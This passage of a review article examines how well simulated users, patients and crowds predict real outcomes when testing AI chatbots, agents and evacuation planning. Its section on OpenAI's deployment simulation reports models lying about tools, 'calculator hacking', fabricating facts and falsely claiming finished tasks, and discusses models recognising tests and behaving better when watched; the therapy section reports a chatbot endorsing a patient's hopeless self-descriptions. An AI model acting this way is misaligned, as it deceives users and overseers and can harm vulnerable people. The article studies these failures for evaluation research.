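The scoring can also hide failures. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the expected state. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that this rule marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Having a model fill in the customer survey didn't solve this, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again.

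The human data also have limits. The participants were playing a role with no money or holiday at stake, so real customers might be less patient. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations for good role-play and careful survey answers, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted. The screening may have removed some of the least cooperative people, so the real gap could be larger.

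Word counts are also a rough guide to behaviour. The score for reacting to errors covers every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Other researchers are already reusing the human conversations to test their own simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), for example, used 483 of them.

### Different users and different failures

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent all real users equally well. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

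One study first changed only the model that played the customer. Across 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Switching simulators could therefore erase or double a measured improvement of a few points. Newer agents may be less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 scored between 39.2 and 44.5 with three simulators. However, simulators that produce similar scores can still behave differently from people.

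Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks for the comparison with people, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded in 50% of these with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. The averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. On the tasks that the agent never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those that it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the difficulty levels came from only five simulated runs per task. An agent with a one-in-five chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

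The match was worse for some groups than for others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

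The difference between the two American dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, the success rate was 33.4%, although that group had just 22 people. A developer who looked only at the simulated average would not see how often the agent failed these customers.

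Prompts also had mixed effects here. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the gap for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving them a name and city from the relevant country brought the simulation 7.9 points closer to Indian participants but moved it 8.6 points further from Kenyan participants.

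Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Simulated customers mostly exposed the agent's errors, such as leaving out information the customer had asked for. With human customers, most failures involved the customer misunderstanding something or following only part of the task. A developer who fixed everything the simulation revealed could still have an agent that handles confused customers badly.

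Blaming the customer for these failures can also be misleading in a safety test. The child who microwaves a metal bowl has made a mistake, but the chatbot could have prevented it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried testing unreleased models on messages that real people have already written. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, which the company announced in June 2026. The researchers take a real conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They do this for a large random sample of conversations and use another model to check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. They also search for new kinds.

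Let X be the new model and Y the old one. The forecast for one kind of misbehaviour, c, is r_c(X → Y), the share of X's replies to Y's conversations that show c. After releasing X, the company can measure r_c(X), the share of X's replies in real use that show c, and check the forecast against it.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

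### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so they made their final forecasts without knowing the outcome.

Some of them were very accurate and others were badly wrong. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

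| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

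Across the GPT-5-series releases, the typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right.

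A much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 is that nothing will change from GPT-5.2. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but did no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. It also beat the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be, so that result supports the method less than it seems to.

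To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. Because users had written their messages to GPT-5.4 itself, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can more easily make a simulation resemble their product than predict what users will type.

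### Rare failures and recognisable tests

OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen ten times a day, but a simulation of a million replies would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Testers still have to look for such failures deliberately.

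Replaying real conversations also makes the tested model less likely to detect a test, which is an advantage because a model that detects one may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. GPT-5.2's own reasoning also rarely referred to being tested during the simulation, but did so in 26.8% of one group of alignment tests.

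Simulated users could also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In the customer-service study, 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. None of these studies tested whether an agent detects such habits and changes its behaviour in response.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but an agent may edit files, search company records or send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model take these actions for real could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with coding agents.

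They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the same response to the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 was then given a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour in simulation were also similar to those in real use. Comparing these rates is a better check than asking a model to identify the real continuation, because a convincing simulated tool response could still lead the agent to act differently.

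### Using public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. They took about 100,000 conversations, mostly short and two to three years old, and had five OpenAI models write new final replies.

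Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private data, but still useful. Over the three models for which Williams and colleagues compared both sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. Simulations based on WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though the WildChat conversations came from older models. However, individual forecasts could be far off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate.

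An outside tester usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grading model raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The kind of conversation affected the error much more. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the other categories. People chatting with ChatGPT in 2023 seldom gave it long tasks, so their conversations provide little evidence about how an agent handles long tasks.

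Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers by how often GPT-5.4 found something misaligned in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were nearly identical. Some of the ranked models were made by OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.4, so the ranking may favour them.

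### The user's next message

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it isn't a closed loop. It can show that a new chatbot tells the child to use a bowl without saying what kind, but not what the child does next. The earlier part of the conversation also took place with the old chatbot, and might have gone differently with the new one.

Williams and colleagues say that, in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But their graders look for faults in a single reply, so they can miss harms like the microwave fire. To continue the conversation, the researchers would need a simulated user who reacts to the new reply as a real person would.

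*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant either challenged or agreed with something the user believed. GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with the real user's. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of agreements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

Luna's reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right:

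| Users who pushed back | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenges the user and is right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Assistant challenges the user and is wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Assistant agrees with the user and is right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Assistant agrees with the user and is wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why the claim was wrong.

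Both this habit and the simulated users' excessive cooperation in the customer-service results can hide a system's faults, although the two findings seem to conflict. Luna might well object if a chatbot agreed that metal bowls are safe in a microwave, but most real users in Huang's data didn't object when the assistant confirmed a mistaken belief.

Other simulators did better in some respects. Like real users, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more often after challenges than after agreements, but it did so about twice as often as they did in both cases. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had already shown, it pushed back against mistaken agreement less often (41.3% of the time, down from 56.6%), but still far more often than real users. These figures are uncertain because language models labelled the users' reactions and decided whether the assistant was right.

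## Can simulated patients show whether a health chatbot is safe?

Researchers and developers also use simulated patients to test health chatbots. A misleading result could be dangerous, because a chatbot that underestimates an emergency may lead someone to stay at home. One large trial ran the same medical cases with real people and with simulated patients, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

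### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues studied whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. *Nature Medicine* published their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each case.

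The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of the scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

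Working alone from the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would. All groups chose the right course of action about equally often, 43% of the time overall, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

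### How the conversations failed

Information was lost both from participant to chatbot and from chatbot to participant. During the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model. They did much better when given the full scenario, so participants had probably left things out. Many participants then failed to include the correct suggestion in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

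Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised them to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

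### The same cases with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. Using a prompt adapted from earlier work on simulated medical interviews, they told the model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep its messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. They also gave it the scenario and the two questions, and it talked to one of the three chatbots until it was ready to answer. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

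| | Chatbot alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chooses the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced roughly half of the drop in naming conditions but none of the drop in choosing what to do. A developer who relied on it would have overestimated how well people use the chatbot. The customer-service simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study similarly made agents look more successful than they were with people.

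The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If ten real people each had a 43% chance of being right, they would all be right or all be wrong less than 1% of the time. Some scenarios are harder than others, so real people would agree more often than that, but 26 out of 30 is still far too many.

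A simulation that gives the wrong average could still be useful if it shows which scenarios cause trouble. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each chatbot across the ten scenarios:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy.

| Slope b | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of action | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

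A slope of 0.33 means real people's accuracy is about 33 percentage points higher in a scenario where every simulated patient succeeds than in one where they all fail. The slopes are well below 1 partly because the simulated scores are nearly all 0% or 100%, and human scores don't spread that widely. Even a simulator that ranked the scenarios correctly could have a slope of 0.5. But the slopes for naming conditions are around zero, so the simulated scores did not indicate which scenarios people would find difficult. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

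The prompt may explain some of this. It specified plain language but included no instruction to forget symptoms or misjudge which ones matter. *VeriSim* (2026) describes simulated patients that communicate less clearly. With these patients, the diagnostic accuracy of two medical language models fell from 78.4% to 62.8% for one and from 79.2% to 63.1% for the other. A tester can therefore make simulated patients harder to diagnose, but needs real conversations to know how much harder they should be.

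Bean's trial was also artificial for its human participants, who read about a headache instead of having one and earned £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse.

### Newer chatbots

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now well out of date. Later studies examine parts of the same problem using newer systems, but none of those described below gave the same cases to both real and simulated patients.

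The largest study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used people's own symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked follow-up questions and were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. For users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the chatbot's top five suggestions included that diagnosis 77.7% of the time.

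This result is encouraging, but it measures the chatbot's list, not what the user decided to do. The closest figure in Bean's trial is the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, which was 65.7% to 73.2%. Asking more questions seems to help the chatbot get information that users leave out, but users must also act on the right suggestion, and many of Bean's participants did not.

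Other researchers have tested newer chatbots without any users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to variations on 60 written cases, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six frontier models gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time on the original test's prompts, and that the presentation of a case affects the errors. When cases were worded more naturally and included objective data, 34 judgements were not urgent enough and 76 were too urgent. With symptoms alone, the figures were 103 and 94. People at home usually have only symptoms to report, so a test that supplies objective data may miss judgements that are not urgent enough, which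 are the more dangerous errors.

### Three kinds of validation

Researchers use "validated" to mean at least three different things when they write about simulated patients:

- **Specification:** the simulated patient has the symptoms, personality and habits that the tester asked for.
- **Realism:** experts who read or talk to the simulated patient find it believable.
- **Prediction:** a chatbot's results with simulated patients match its results with real ones.

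To be useful in a safety test, simulated patients must predict what happens when real patients use the chatbot. Of the studies in this section, only Bean's tested whether they do, and the simulated patients predicted this poorly. The trial didn't report whether clinicians found them realistic.

Realism is easier to achieve. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) created 44 simulated patients with GPT-4o and asked people to tell their replies from those of real patients. People identified the simulated replies correctly less often than they would have by guessing. But a reader judges one patient at a time, and patients who are each believable can still be far too similar to one another.

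*The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models act as patients and fill in standard psychiatric questionnaires. Simulated patients with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times less than real people did. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the items, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. Because the simulated patients reported almost every symptom to some degree, they couldn't test whether a chatbot detects that a symptom is absent.

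The simulated patients also didn't follow their specifications very well. Those specified as having mild depression had a median score of 12, above the mild range of 5 to 9. Basing each patient on a real person's symptoms restored half to two-thirds of the variation in interviews.

Specification and realism can also conflict. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients that they had specified themselves. The simulator with more varied behaviour scored lower on staying in role, perhaps because realistic behaviour isn't always consistent.

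Experts and users may also judge a chatbot differently. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used chatbots to prepare for medical appointments. Clinicians' assessments of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' own.

### Simulated patients at risk of suicide

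VERA-MH, from the mental-health company Spring Health, is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an early version against clinicians' judgement.

Clinicians wrote ten patient profiles. Each specified a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and how openly the person would talk about it (low, moderate or high disclosure). Each of three language models played every patient with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Six clinicians rated the chatbots' safety, with three reading each conversation, and a language model judge applied the same criteria.

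The judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other, scoring 0.81 compared with their 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rated half of the conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot never properly checked whether the user was suicidal or in danger. The test caught 77% to 85% of the failings that the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on the model used as judge.

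These figures validate only the scoring. To assess the simulated patients, Bentley and colleagues used ratings from five of the clinicians, leaving out one who had helped write the profiles. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the specified level 71.6% of the time. When they didn't match, the ratings were nearly always lower.

Disclosure was much less reliable. Ratings matched the specification only 36.5% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from picking one of three levels at random. Ratings were above the specified level about as often as below it. This is a serious weakness, because a person who hides suicidal thoughts is the hardest for a chatbot to help. If a simulated patient who is supposed to be guarded talks openly, the chatbot can pass without being tested on that problem.

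On a five-point scale for realism, the clinicians gave the simulated patients a median rating of 4 for how they presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians' main complaint was repetition, which the developers say they have since reduced. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, and all the study's authors hold shares in it, so an outside team might reach different conclusions. The study provides evidence about specification and realism but none about prediction, since every patient was simulated.

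### Simulated patients with alcohol problems

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated up to four weekly therapy sessions because harm in therapy can build up slowly. They call the method automated clinical red teaming. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a system can fail.

They built 15 patients with alcohol use disorder by combining five types of drinker, taken from a survey of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence, with three levels of readiness to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients. After each chatbot message, Gemini updated ten ratings of the patient's state of mind, such as hopelessness and craving, then replied. Between sessions, a model wrote an account of the patient's week and decided whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse.

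The researchers had the simulated patients fill in clinical questionnaires to check that they showed their assigned traits. The answers closely followed those traits, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. This is a fairly easy test because the prompt already contained the assigned level of hopelessness. The simulated people in Weatherhead and colleagues' study passed a similar test but still made too few of the mistakes that real people make.

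Nine evaluators, six professionals and three graduate students, rated the simulated patients' realism at an average of 3.77 out of 5. Several praised the patients' contradictions and defensiveness, but one said a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". The evaluators had read each patient's profile and simulated thoughts, which a real therapist can't do.

The researchers then gave 30 simulated patients to each of several chatbots, running the more common types of drinker more than once. Two of the chatbots had instructions for motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. For comparison, another group read a government booklet about drinking:

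| | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The therapy instructions made ChatGPT's results worse, which the researchers hadn't expected. In the Character.AI transcripts, they found the chatbot kept agreeing with patients' bleak metaphors and elaborating on them. When one patient compared themselves to a broken tool that people throw away, the chatbot accepted the comparison.

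These numbers can't be read as forecasts. Four of the 30 patients who only read a booklet died by suicide within four simulated weeks, which is far above any plausible real rate. The model that wrote up each week had a list of ten kinds of adverse event to choose from, which may have made it more likely to include them. The ranking of the chatbots may be unreliable too. One evaluator described a conversation as two AIs stuck in a loop, so some of the spiralling may have come from the simulated patient. Steenstra and colleagues did not compare any of these outcomes with those of real patients.

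### When testing on people would be unethical

Despite these weaknesses, the case for using simulated patients is strong when the people at risk are vulnerable. A trial that assigned suicidal people to an untested chatbot could cause the deaths it was meant to prevent. Even Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants. But people in danger are already using chatbots. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT.

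Simulation also allows experiments that no ethics committee would approve with real patients. Steenstra and colleagues included a chatbot instructed to shame patients and never show empathy. All 30 of its simulated patients quit after one session, and it scored worse than the real products on most measures of care. The test could therefore at least tell abuse from ordinary treatment. The experiment also revealed a flaw in counting crises. The abusive chatbot had fewer recorded suicidal crises than the others, probably because its patients left before they could express one.

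Human role-players could be used instead, and they may imitate patients better in some ways. In data used in *The Average Patient*, students who pretended to be injured for money answered "not at all" about as often as genuinely injured students with the same scores. The models gave that answer at most 37% as often. However, role-players are slow and expensive to use, and a chatbot's words don't affect them as they might affect someone in crisis.

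The case for simulation is strongest when the aim is to find bad replies, because the simulated patients then need to cover the range of things real patients might say, but not match how often they say them. A clinician can see that it is dangerous for a chatbot to agree with a patient who calls themselves worthless, however rare such patients are.

A test that finds no problems is much weaker evidence, because the simulation may have left out the patients who would have exposed one. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, sessions with distrustful simulated patients were nearly eight times as likely to end in an error as sessions with neutral ones. The paper attributes these errors to the simulated patients, not the chatbots. If testers discard the sessions that end in errors, they lose some of the distrustful patients, who are among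 the people a hospital most needs to reach.

Researchers could test a simulator's predictions without putting anyone at new risk by running simulated patients through treatments that real patients have already completed, such as an education booklet or a course of counselling, and comparing the simulated outcomes with the recorded ones. A simulator that predicted far more suicides among booklet readers than were recorded would fail this test before anyone used it to judge a chatbot.

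## Can simulated crowds and leaders guide crisis planning?

Emergency planners can't expose people to a real fire to study how they evacuate, and people in a drill may behave differently because they know there is no fire. Planners can use computer simulations instead. Many of these move each simulated person towards an exit, slow them down where the crowd is dense, and record how long the building takes to empty. They are good for finding doorways that are too narrow, but they leave out behaviour such as going back for a spouse or assuming the alarm is a test.

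### Decisions and bodies

Newer simulators use a language model for those decisions and conventional rules for movement. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three levels. When something happens, such as an alarm, a neighbour's message or visible smoke, the language model chooses the simulated person's goal, which might be to ignore it, leave, collect dependants or stop to help someone. The model then picks a route. A conventional path-finding program moves the person a few steps at a time through the area they can see, so they don't discover a blocked street until it comes into view. Two neighbours can therefore respond differently to the same siren, while the path-finding program prevents physically impossible movements such as walking through walls.

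In one check, Mendoza and colleagues placed two simulated people near a fire that didn't spread and sent them home. The one described as cautious took a longer route along the edge of the map, while the one described as risk-prone passed closer to the fire. This shows that the simulated people follow their descriptions, but not that a real cautious person would take that detour.

### Graduation day at Carnegie Mellon

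Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe an attempt to build a simulation that emergency planners would use. They worked with their university's emergency preparedness team for about 16 months, from May 2024 to August 2025, and went through five versions:

| Version | Simulated people | Subject | Planners' response |
|---|---|---|---|
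| 1 | 100 | Students sharing messages about a lockdown | Doubted that anyone could check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Listed what was missing, such as aisles, volunteers and disabled people |
| 3 | 3,000 | Severe weather in the real stadium | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| 4 | About 13,000 | The whole ceremony, including families | Agreed that it matched a normal exit |
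| 5 | About 13,000 | Changes to exits, volunteers and announcements | Considered three proposals |

In the final system, GPT-4.1 makes the decisions. Each simulated person gets a description of where they are, who is nearby and how far away the four exits are. Most also belong to a group of friends or relatives and can read its chat. The model returns a destination and, for people in groups, a message to the others. Hand-written rules then move the person, more slowly in a dense crowd and at two-thirds of the standard speed if they have mobility needs. Fifty simulated volunteers recommend exits. When someone heading for a different exit passes a volunteer, their whole group has a 50% chance of stopping to reconsider.

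The planners came to trust the tool because they could compare it with an event they already knew. They could not check the first version because much of what people say in an emergency is in private channels. Graduation, however, happens every year and can be observed. In May 2025 the researchers and planners watched the stadium empty and saw that more than half of those attending were relatives or friends. The worst congestion formed near the family seats, where students went to find their families. The simulation had contained no families. Once the researchers added them, the simulated crowd left in much the same way as the real one, which had taken about 20 minutes. One planner said this gave the team "some baseline trust".

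The researchers then simulated a severe-weather warning and measured how long 80% of the crowd took to leave. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. A few months earlier, the planners had used the third version to work out where volunteers were most needed. The later result depends partly on an adjustable setting, the 50% chance that a group reconsiders. If real crowds nearly always listened to volunteers, the volunteers' positions might matter more.

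The project produced three proposals: open the northwest exit, train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and use different procedures for different emergencies. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *别问AI像不像人了，先问它在灾难里能不能逃命* (2026), reports that the university wrote all three into its standard procedures. According to Li and colleagues, the university adopted only the second and third. The new exit, which had the clearest benefit in the simulation, went to a feasibility review.

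None of this has been tested in a real emergency. Li and colleagues say that their best checks involved routine conditions and that they did not test whether the changes make people safer. A normal exit is a reasonable test of the seating plan, the walking speeds and the pull of waiting families, but it gives almost no evidence about who would believe a bomb threat.

### What people did in wildfires

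Surveys after a disaster allow a more direct comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, used three surveys of people who had been through wildfires, including the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado, to test FLARE, a system that predicts whether each person left or stayed.

FLARE first uses statistics to find the survey answers that best predict how threatened people felt. A language model then describes the danger to the person and to their home, rates each from 1 to 5, and makes a prediction. During training, the program stores wrong predictions with the model's explanation of each error, and it retrieves similar cases when making a prediction about a new person. On average, FLARE performed 20.47% better than conventional statistical models based on the same theory of how people respond to warnings. Chen and colleagues also report that FLARE transferred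 well from one fire to another.

This is better evidence than a believable story about an evacuee, because the answers came from people who had faced a fire. But FLARE learned from part of the survey data, and its inputs include facts a planner wouldn't know in advance, such as whether a resident was aware of an evacuation order. It also predicts only whether people leave. Mendoza and colleagues point out that planners also need to know when and how people leave, since a road that can carry everyone over six hours may jam if they all set out within one hour.

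R-SEAT's *Persona-Based Hurricane Evacuation Travel Demand Analysis* describes a Florida project that aims to collect data from people before a hurricane strikes. The team will survey households in the rural Panhandle and use the answers to build simulated evacuees. Transport planners will then be able to feed the results into existing traffic models.

### From accurate individuals to an accurate crowd

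A simulator could predict nearly every individual correctly and still be wrong about the crowd. Suppose 100 people in a hall hear an alarm and watch one another before deciding what to do. The first will leave regardless. The second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. Each departure prompts the next, so everyone gets out.

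Suppose a simulation describes 99 of these people perfectly but has the second wait for two departures instead of one. The first person leaves, nobody follows, and 99 people stay in the hall. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in the 1970s to explain how two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. Few real crowds are so finely balanced, but whenever people take their cue from others, an error in simulating one person can spread to the rest.

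Variation between people matters for the same reason. On average, the people in the hall wait until about 50 others have left before they leave themselves. If a simulation gave everyone that average, nobody would leave. Simulated populations usually vary too little, as the digital twins and simulated patients did. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies found this problem. A simulated evacuation can therefore lack the people who would leave first.

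Simulated people also tend to make the same mistakes, because they usually run on the same model. If 13,000 people each misjudged the best exit at random, many of the errors would cancel out. But if the model makes everyone five percentage points too likely to choose the north exit, about 650 extra people will arrive there in every run and slow down everyone behind them.

Realistic crowd behaviour also doesn't show that the simulated people are realistic, because their errors can cancel out. If the simulated graduates walk too slowly but spend too little time looking for their parents, the stadium could still empty in 20 minutes. The two errors would no longer cancel in a bomb threat, when finding their parents might matter much more.

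### The argument over validation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, argue that validation is the central weakness of this field. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many programmed individuals interact and researchers observe what the group does. The individuals in such models have long been too simple, and it has been hard to show that the results match anything real. Larooij and Törnberg accept that language models may help make the individuals less simple. But after a systematic review of the new simulations, they concluded that researchers had not dealt adequately with validation.

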